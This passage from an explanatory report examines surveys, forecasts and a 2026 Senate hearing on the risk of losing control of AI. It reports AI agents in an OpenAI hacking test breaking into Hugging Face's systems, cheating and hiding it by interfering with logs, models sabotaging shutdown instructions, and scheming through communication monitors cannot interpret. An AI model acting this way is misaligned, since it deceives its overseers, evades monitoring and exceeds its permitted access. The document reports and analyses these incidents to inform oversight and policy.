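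Some of the spread may come from the wording, since "outside human control" could mean one stray agent or a permanent, global loss of control. The answers about catastrophe suggest that many respondents had something limited in mind. Only 26% thought AI had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many must therefore think AI could well escape human control without killing millions. Some may have imagined incidents like the one OpenAI disclosed six days after the survey closed.

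### Whether anyone would notice in time

According to the survey report's foreword, practitioners disagree about whether anyone would notice a loss of control in time, but no multiple-choice question tested this directly. The closest one asked whether reliable warning signs would appear before AI reached human-level abilities in every field, and 39% were confident while 39% were sceptical. But someone could expect those signs and still doubt that anyone would notice a loss of control.

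The evidence on loss of control comes from written comments. Several respondents feared a slow erosion of oversight more than a sudden failure. One worried about not knowing which tasks people had handed to AI, which backups had disappeared and "what human skills atrophied". Another expected warning signs but wondered whether anyone would be prepared for what followed. Respondents also complained that there is no framework for deciding how to respond to a warning. Without one, noticing a problem early would be of limited use, as it was at OpenAI in June 2026, when staff traced an alert to their own agents and let the test continue.

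The 42 people who chose to answer the cybersecurity questions also considered whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope. None were highly confident, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The most common answer, from 48%, was that it depends entirely on how people implement the system. An engineer might consider that the only sensible answer. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this group as mostly cybersecurity experts, but only 16% of the full sample, or about 18 people, named cybersecurity as an area of expertise. The group's answers therefore may not reflect technical opinion.

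### Estimating a risk and accepting it

An official cannot decide what to do from a probability of 33% alone. The engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using economic data to work out how much risk people accept, assuming that society gradually finds a reasonable balance between risks and benefits. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) instead asked people directly. They had 76 members of the League of Women Voters consider 30 activities and technologies and judge separately how risky each one was, how much risk would be acceptable, and how much benefit it brought.

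The participants generally thought current risks were unacceptably high. This is a problem for Starr's method, because people may live with a risk they have never accepted. Their judgments of existing risk had little to do with benefit, but they were willing to accept more risk from activities they considered more beneficial. People who agree about how dangerous an activity is can therefore still disagree about whether to allow it.

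Suppose the electricity company now wants an AI system to run its whole network, and two officials must decide whether to permit it. Both think there is a 5% chance that the company will lose control of the system, causing a blackout costing £10 billion. Both also expect the system to save £800 million whether or not the blackout happens. The first official approves the plan because the saving is greater than the expected loss of £500 million (5% of £10 billion). The second refuses because they will not accept more than a 1% chance of a national blackout, however much money the system saves.

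The two officials disagree because they accept different levels of risk, not because either is wrong about the facts. The first would approve the system at any probability below 8%, and the second only at 1% or less, so they will disagree whenever their shared estimate is between those figures. If engineers run more tests and lower the estimate from 5% to 3%, the result will be useful but the officials will still disagree, whereas both will approve if the estimate falls to 0.5%.

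*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as having put the chance of an AI catastrophe at roughly 10% to 25%, while their companies continue to develop the technology. This doesn't prove that they find such a risk acceptable, because they may believe that rivals would build the same systems anyway and that by stopping they would lose influence without removing the danger. The paper also examines how high a probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner should tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth. This is the first official's calculation on a much larger scale, and the second official would object to it for the same reason.

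### Where practitioners set the limit

Leading in AI could make a country richer and more powerful, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked what risk of catastrophe would be worth tolerating for those gains. The largest group, 35%, set the limit below 1%. Another 26% set it at 5% or higher, including 12% who would accept 20% or more. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

The survey's best-known result is that 61% of respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at or above the level they considered acceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), attributes this view to "a majority of national security experts". But only 56 people gave a usable answer to both questions, so the 61% represents about 34 people, or 31% of everyone surveyed.

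"At or above" also includes nine people whose estimate and limit fell in the same range. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% and would accept 4% could be in this group, even though their estimate is below their limit. About 25 people put the risk in a higher range than their limit, and about 22 put it in a lower one. The result is better described as a nearly even split among those who answered.

In the whole sample, 38% wanted a balance between speed and safety in AI development, 32% leaned toward safety and 29% leaned toward speed. Only 12% wanted to prioritise safety strongly, although people who think the risk already exceeds their limit might be expected to want development to slow down. Some respondents may doubt that slowing down in one country would reduce the risk, and others may not have thought much about their limit before the survey. How officials act in a simulated crisis may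 be a better guide to what they would tolerate.

The 24% who named no limit had a respectable reason to hesitate. Fischhoff writes in *Acceptable Risk* that the acceptable level of risk is perhaps the most widely sought quantity in managing hazardous technologies. But Cole and Withey (1981) doubted in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions* that anyone could identify a threshold acceptable to society as a whole.

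Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that it may be more urgent to decide which actions to rule out regardless of the odds. The practitioners agreed much more on this question: 96% said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70% opposed letting AI start military actions that could escalate a conflict between states. People with very different estimates can support the same prohibition. But a prohibition only restricts what people choose to permit, and nobody at OpenAI had permitted its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

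### What this sample can and cannot show

The Institute for Security and Technology recruited respondents through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations. People who consider AI an important problem were probably more likely to accept, which may have raised the estimates of risk. The Future of Life Institute funded the work, and its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The authors say they alone are responsible for their conclusions, and the results contain no evidence that the funder influenced the answers.

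The larger problem is that the published results, including the appendices, do not separate technical from non-technical respondents on loss of control. The report mentions that opinions about AI's opportunities differed by profession, but gives no figures.

The institute could compare technical and non-technical respondents using its own data, though the sample is small. The spread of the answers suggests a standard deviation of around 35 percentage points. If half of the 111 respondents were technical, their average estimate would have to differ from the others' by nearly 20 points for the survey to be likely to detect the gap. It could miss a smaller difference that would still matter to a committee.

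### Legislators and local officials

Surveys of legislators have asked mainly about regulation. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 US state legislators in December 2021 and received responses from 129 offices, slightly under 2%. Of these, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately rather than wait. Given a choice between two statements, 73% said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, and the rest said these risks would not be too difficult to address.

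Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about the risks (76% and 70%), but 67% of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, based on surveys in 2022 and 2023, likewise found stronger and more consistent support for regulation among Democrats. Many of the local officials felt underprepared and inadequately informed to make decisions about AI.

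The state legislators may only superficially resemble the pair who agreed on 5% and chose opposite policies. A Republican who distrusts regulation would oppose it for AI even if they were no more willing than a Democrat to accept the risk. The answers are also poor evidence of how legislators view loss of control in 2026, because they were given before ChatGPT existed and the phrase "social and ethical risks" probably made many legislators think of privacy or biased hiring decisions.

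Newer surveys have not filled the gap. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports a March poll in which 40 members of the Ohio legislature answered six questions about AI. Most used it in their work, but there was confusion about how to regulate it and who should do so. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of the congressional aides surveyed favoured a combination of federal and state rules. Aides who agree on which level of government should act may have very different fears about AI.

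Officials sometimes repeat an expert's estimate without giving one of their own. In February 2026 Baroness Berger asked the British government when it expected AI superintelligence to arrive. Lord Leong, answering for the government, said some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. Such an answer doesn't show whether the speaker agrees with the experts.

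### What the public demands

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians in which 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland whose team ran the survey, argues in the article for stronger regulation. The article names no outside sponsor.

Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight and calculates that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying. The aviation figure rests on recorded deaths, about 150 a year, while the AI figure is a yearly average that Noetel derives from forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100. The comparison is useful for showing how large a risk even a small chance of catastrophe is, but it makes a forecast look like an accident record.

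Respondents may not have taken the aviation standard literally either. When Noetel's team asked about accepting a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years, only half refused. A 1% chance is 300,000 times the risk of dying on a single flight. Many people who wanted AI to be as safe as flying must therefore have been willing to consider a far greater risk for a large benefit.

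On this measure, the American practitioners were similar to the Australian public. Among practitioners who named a limit, about 46% would accept only a risk below 1%. The benefits on offer and the countries were different, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, there is no sign in these figures that experience in government makes people much more tolerant of catastrophic risk.

Eighty percent of Australians also supported delaying advanced AI by ten years if this would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. These answers are more informative than the aviation comparison because the questions specified both the delay and the reduction in risk.

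*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely American voters by the AI Policy Institute, found that 86% agreed the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. It also found that 84% considered the risk of losing control serious and wanted Congress to address it. The institute designed and ran the poll itself, using people who had signed up for online panels.

For these two questions, people only said whether they agreed with a statement, and they were not told of any trade-offs. Some people will agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement. When the institute made voters choose between stricter oversight of advanced AI and a lighter approach, 62% to 78% chose stricter oversight. The alternatives mattered even more for data centres: 57% would ban a local data centre if the alternative was to allow it with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would ban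 it if the alternative was to allow it with safety requirements.

The poll also did not define "off switch", which could mean cutting the power to a data centre or withdrawing access to a model while leaving the computers running. A guarantee means little if the system can defeat it, and researchers have documented AI models sabotaging shutdown instructions in controlled tests. Voters can decide how much a reliable switch is worth to them, but they need engineers to tell them whether one exists.

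Some British legislators want a similar power. The group ControlAI lists more than 100 UK lawmakers as supporters of its campaign to prevent human extinction from AI. It also advised on a 2026 amendment that would let the government order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that 11 MPs from three parties sponsored the amendment. Legislators who sign up to a campaign are not a representative sample, and supporting the power doesn't show when they would use it. A minister would have to judge how likely the AI was to cause serious harm and whether that risk justified cutting off everyone who depended on the data centres.

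## Who has forecast AI more accurately

That minister would want advice from people with a good record of judging such probabilities. AI researchers, officials and the public give different odds of losing control of AI, and their past forecasts could help show whose odds to trust. Researchers have kept several records of AI forecasts since 2021. They have mostly scored AI specialists, members of the public and proven forecasters, and have not scored legislators or other officials as a group.

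### Scoring a probability

About one in twenty events forecast at 5% should happen, so a 5% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happens. Researchers therefore judge a series of forecasts. They can check calibration, which is whether events happen as often as forecast, or calculate the Brier score. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) explains that forecasting tournaments use this score. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

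Suppose the electricity company tests ten versions of its repair agent, and two of them try to connect to an outside computer. Beforehand, the finance manager gave every version a 20% chance of trying. The finance manager is perfectly calibrated and scores (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.16. The operations manager gave 70% to the two versions that tried and 10% to the other eight, and scores (2 × 0.3² + 8 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.026. The operations manager is less well calibrated, because both versions given 70% tried to connect and none of those given 10% did. But the operations manager gets a much better score, because they could tell which versions were dangerous.

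Scores from different tournaments are hard to compare. Some organisers use an older version of the formula that doubles the result for yes-or-no questions. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives 0.32 as the score of someone who is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time, a score that would be 0.16 on the scale used here. Easy questions also produce better scores than hard ones, so forecasters can be compared fairly only if they answer the same questions.

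### The Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 169 participants were specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, generalists who had done very well in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions whose answers were known within two years.

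According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions online, first with others of their own type and later in groups that mixed specialists and superforecasters, before submitting final forecasts. The institute offered money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations.

The median AI specialist gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.38%, according to figures from The Economist in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse*.

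The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. That pattern seems to reflect a general difference in outlook, since knowledge of AI can't easily explain it.

Months of discussion changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed because they faced no prospect of soon being embarrassed by being proved wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. Participants have offered a more practical explanation, saying that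 they argued through written comments, often waited a week for a reply, and had forgotten the details by the time it came.

The specialists were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and many members of that movement consider AI catastrophe a leading problem. The specialists also dropped out more often (51% against 19%). AI researchers in general might have made forecasts closer to those of the superforecasters.

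The institute could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so it partly rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. Those who did this well tended to give lower estimates of every risk. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because someone can predict other people's forecasts well without being good at predicting what will happen. Superforecasters did better at predicting participants' forecasts mainly because they were better at predicting those of other superforecasters.

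Very small probabilities are also hard to measure. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, and showed them different examples for guidance, the typical answer was about a million times lower. Specialists and superforecasters are more used to such numbers, but nobody has tested how much the wording would change their answers.

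### The first results

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four advances in AI that did happen:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
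| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists were closer on all four results, but both groups badly underestimated progress. If these were simple yes-or-no forecasts, the specialists' Brier score would be about 0.58 and the superforecasters' about 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The four results are not independent, because language models improved faster than most people expected and this affected all of them.

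The specialists may have forecast AI more accurately because they expected technology in general to advance quickly, rather than because they knew more about AI. Specialists also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, but there they were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable energy was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50.

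Across all 38 questions, specialists answering questions in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual specialists and superforecasters were no more accurate than two simple methods, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. These methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow changes.

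Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. A committee could likewise collect independent estimates before its members talk and take the median.

Specialists may also learn faster from their mistakes in their own field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises an experiment in which the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress in the first year. By the second year, the AI experts' calibration had improved, while the superforecasters still underestimated progress. The experiment was small and covered only one kind of question, but it suggests that technical knowledge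 helps people understand why a forecast failed.

### What concerned and sceptical forecasters disagree about

Because the tournament had changed so few minds, the institute tried a more intensive discussion in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics who were not. The concerned participants were all specialists suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

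The concerned and sceptical groups still hardly changed their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to the danger, a reason that had little to do with the sceptics' arguments.

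Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. The two groups also largely agreed that AI would become powerful. Both gave a median chance of about 90% that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

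Only some of these are technical questions. Someone who trains models may know more about how models acquire goals, but a diplomat or an emergency planner may know more about how governments respond to a threat. Sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants noted that more intelligent species, such as humans, had often wiped out less intelligent ones. Concerned participants were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, and sceptics wanted demonstrations.

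Participants looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was a finding by METR or a similar testing organisation that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Yet the institute calculated that learning whether this had happened would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for one typical pair. OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents were closer than any theoretical argument to the real demonstrations that sceptics wanted. But breaking into another company's systems does not necessarily show that an agent can survive an attempt to switch it off.

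Some sceptics did not think their low estimates justified doing less. One wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy, since both were far too high. A regulator with a strict enough limit on acceptable risk would not need to know which group was right.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since 2025 the institute has put new questions to a standing panel almost every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks, so many of them had probably never built an AI system.

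The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy professionals. Its panel is one of the closest available comparisons of technical and non-technical professionals. The groups were probably large enough to reveal a gap of half a standard deviation, like the one on the electricity company's committee, but a smaller gap might have been missed. The early questions were also about AI's progress and effects rather than loss of control.

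The differences between these professionals and the public were larger. The table gives median forecasts from April to June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task AI will complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, in hours of human work | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3 |
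| Year AI will complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The public thought a major harm event, defined as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, was much less likely than the experts did. In the German study, however, the public thought losing control was much more likely than the experts did. The two surveys asked about different outcomes in different countries, but together they suggest that lay people don't always see more danger. Many experts who doubt that people will lose control of AI altogether may still expect it to cause a fatal accident.

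Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than the experts do. They expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years earlier than the experts do, and between mid-2025 and spring 2026 they raised their estimates of AI's impact by about twice as much. They may have learned from their earlier mistakes, although the panel's superforecasters may not be the same people who took part in 2022.

It is too early to rank the groups because few of the panel's questions have been settled, but in several early results progress came sooner than the forecasts implied. On 8 May 2026, before the survey closed, METR measured one model at 3 hours 6 minutes, which was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two groups' forecasts. In an earlier wave, the median expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test. The Forecasting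 Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached 33% soon after that survey closed.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026 (Live Science, September 2026). The experts' Brier score on this question is a respectable 0.16, but the score does not reflect how early the solution came, 14 years before the deadline. A regulator who had planned for the late 2030s would have been badly unprepared.

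The wording of the panel's questions has also caused a problem. For one set of scenarios, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would eventually choose each one, then reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. It revised its report after critics pointed this out.

### Forecasts made before the 2026 incidents

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and social media. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI capable of doing every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

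The forecasters predicted the best scores on several tests accurately. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they predicted 40% and the best score was 40.7%. Their least accurate forecast was for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they predicted 62% and the best score was 82%. OpenAI was testing hacking skill when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so even people who expected rapid progress had underestimated the ability that mattered most in that incident.

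The same forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its own models. They gave a 65% chance that the autonomy rating, which covered abilities such as avoiding shutdown, would rise from low to medium. They gave 60% for a similar rise in cybersecurity and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as for saying 50% each time. The forecasts were about how OpenAI would classify its models, not how the models would behave.

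Forecasters who expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030 scored about the same overall as those who expected it later. Even successful forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster recalls that a mid-January prediction about the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked too cautious by early March.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's questions on major harm closed on 10 June 2026, six weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. Its forecasters most often expected harm from cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, so they were considering relevant dangers. But the summer's incidents caused far too little damage to count as a major harm event, and none of these questions was about an agent escaping a test and breaking into another company's systems.

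The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned about poor monitoring came closest to predicting what happened. Their warning was useful, but nobody can give it a Brier score because the account of it includes no probability or date. If staff at AI companies often give warnings that come to nothing, this one is weaker evidence of the two employees' judgment than it seems. A company could measure how often warnings come true by asking employees to attach a probability and a deadline to each one and recording the outcomes.

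### From capability to catastrophe

Most of these scored forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and people who predict capabilities well are not necessarily reliable about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions and their estimates of any long-term risk.

One reason is that capability is only one step in the argument. The median expert on the panel gave a 2% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid, so a good capability forecast would help choose between these figures. But in the concerned-sceptical study, the two sides' estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150, even though both expected powerful AI this century.

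Waiting to see what happens won't settle which group was more accurate either. Suppose an official in 2022 had thought the AI specialists' 12% and the superforecasters' 2.1% equally likely to be the right estimate of catastrophe by 2100. If the century ends without one, the official's confidence in the superforecasters should rise only from 50% to 53%, because both groups thought a catastrophe was unlikely. A catastrophe would raise confidence in the specialists to 85%, but too late to be useful.

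The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems had probably matched the best human forecasters by July 2026 on a test of questions about real events. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had objected to earlier comparisons because the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but says researchers still need to learn how well they do on other kinds. Questions about loss of control are among those other kinds, and an official who asked an AI system about them would also be relying on the technology being assessed.

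Good overall calibration can hide errors in the most important areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled forecasts from four public platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### When to trust experience

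In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgment, and Klein for studying how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions quickly. They agreed that the environment must be regular enough for some signs to predict what comes next, and that the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

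Some parts of a control failure come close to meeting these conditions. Security staff deal with alerts constantly and often learn within hours whether an intrusion was real. People who test models also get quick results, but each new model may behave differently, so some of what they have learned goes out of date. AISI discovered this when it relied on an old judgment about internet access.

Judging whether a model is hiding something is much harder, because feedback can be misleading. If a model successfully conceals its behaviour, the overseer sees a well-behaved model and trusts it more. Even without concealment, feedback may come late or not at all. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest incident, and until then anyone who had judged that test run safe had no sign that they were wrong.

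Nobody has much experience of larger losses of control, but some of the work of responding to one would be familiar. Someone who has managed many power cuts has seen which hospitals' generators fail and how long repairs take, and has found out quickly when a guess was wrong. If an AI system brought down the power grid, that person would probably judge how long the hospitals could cope more reliably than an AI researcher would, but their experience wouldn't help them judge whether the system would try again.

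## What legislators and witnesses say in hearings on AI

Nobody has scored legislators' forecasts about AI, but legislators do question AI specialists in public hearings, where both groups discuss the same control failure at the same time. However, a witness's job is to explain and recommend, while a legislator's is to decide what should become law.

The most useful example is "Rogue AI", a US Senate subcommittee hearing that Josh Hawley chaired on 30 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026) page lists the five witnesses' jobs but not their training. Chris Painter is president of METR, Marius Hobbhahn is chief executive of Apollo Research, and Paul Ohm is a law professor at Georgetown University. Kurt Gaudette is a senior vice president at Dragos, which protects industrial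 control systems. Daniel Kokotajlo runs a small research nonprofit and previously worked at OpenAI, where his job included forecasting the future of AI.

Job titles don't always show who has technical training. Ohm, the only law professor on the panel, studied computer science and worked as a programmer before becoming a lawyer. Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal are both former state attorneys general. At an earlier hearing, transcribed in Tech Policy Press' *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*, Blumenthal called enforcement "absolutely key" for a former law enforcer and suggested that Hawley felt the same. By Blumenthal's own account, legal experience affected what he looked for in AI policy.

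### How the agents failed

*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports Painter's description of what OpenAI's agents had done. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a test of hacking ability. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Painter called the breach "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

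A senator who had thought of the breach as a burglary would have learned that it was a by-product of the agents' cheating and concealment. Better security at Hugging Face might have stopped the breach, but the agents would still have been deceiving OpenAI.

Hobbhahn spoke about scheming, which *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) defines as models knowingly deceiving people to pursue their own goals. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, because researchers had already seen this in an OpenAI model the year before. Gallego then asked how anyone could monitor such a system. Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical solution yet and training other models to translate seemed "very brittle".

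Gallego's questions were about whether anyone would notice a loss of control in time. Asking them required no training in machine learning, but only someone who followed the research could have answered them.

Gaudette described a case of AI misuse rather than loss of control. In Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system had directed a human attacker towards a water utility's control network and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had taken the ordinary security precaution of changing its default passwords. Gaudette was as technical as the AI researchers on the panel, but he had dealt with different failures in his work.

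### How likely it is

The witnesses gave few probabilities. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) guessed there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. Hobbhahn thought fully automated AI researchers could arrive within two years. Both forecasts were about what AI will be able to do, not about catastrophe.

Kokotajlo explained the technical problem to the senators with an argument rather than a number. He said people will probably become less able to notice a misaligned system as systems improve, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting good enough at hacking to tamper with the evidence. The senators could follow each step but would have needed other specialists to assess its strength.

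LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley was unsure whether AI would lead to human extinction but deeply concerned about attacks by AI agents that were already happening. He had sounded more alarmed about three weeks earlier in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In it, he pointed out that three Anthropic researchers had publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Hawley did not give his own estimate in the letter or at the hearing.

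### Who should pay

Hawley's main concern was liability, and he proposed the principle "if you break it, you pay for it." A legislator can adopt this rule without estimating how likely harm is, because the rule leaves that estimate to the company.

Suppose the electricity company's repair agent has a 2% chance each year of damaging another firm's systems, costing that firm £5 million. Monitoring that would prevent the damage costs £60,000 a year. The expected damage is £100,000 a year, so the monitoring is worth buying. The company will buy it if it has to pay for whatever its agent breaks. If it expects to escape payment half the time, its expected bill falls to £50,000 and it won't buy the monitoring. The legislator can write the liability rule without knowing the 2% figure, because the company is the one that has to weigh the risk, and it employs engineers who can try to estimate it.

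The rule works less well as the damage grows. A company worth £1 billion can lose at most £1 billion, even if it causes £10 billion of damage, so it has too little reason to be careful. If people permanently lost control of AI, there might be nobody left to sue. The rule is much better suited to failures the size of Hawley's examples, a crashed hospital emergency room and a bank that could not give people their money.

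Hawley's bill is also narrower than his slogan. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he planned to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk. A court would therefore still have to consider probability when deciding how serious the risk had been, as well as what the company knew. Ohm recommended strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took reasonable care, for cases where AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. That is closer to Hawley's slogan. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced their bill the next day, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

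Criminal law is harder to apply. Ohm told the senators that if they took the reports on the OpenAI incident and replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", the result would read like a criminal indictment. But that change adds a person who meant to break in, and the real case has no such person. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that under the main US hacking law, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, would not expect charges under the current law.

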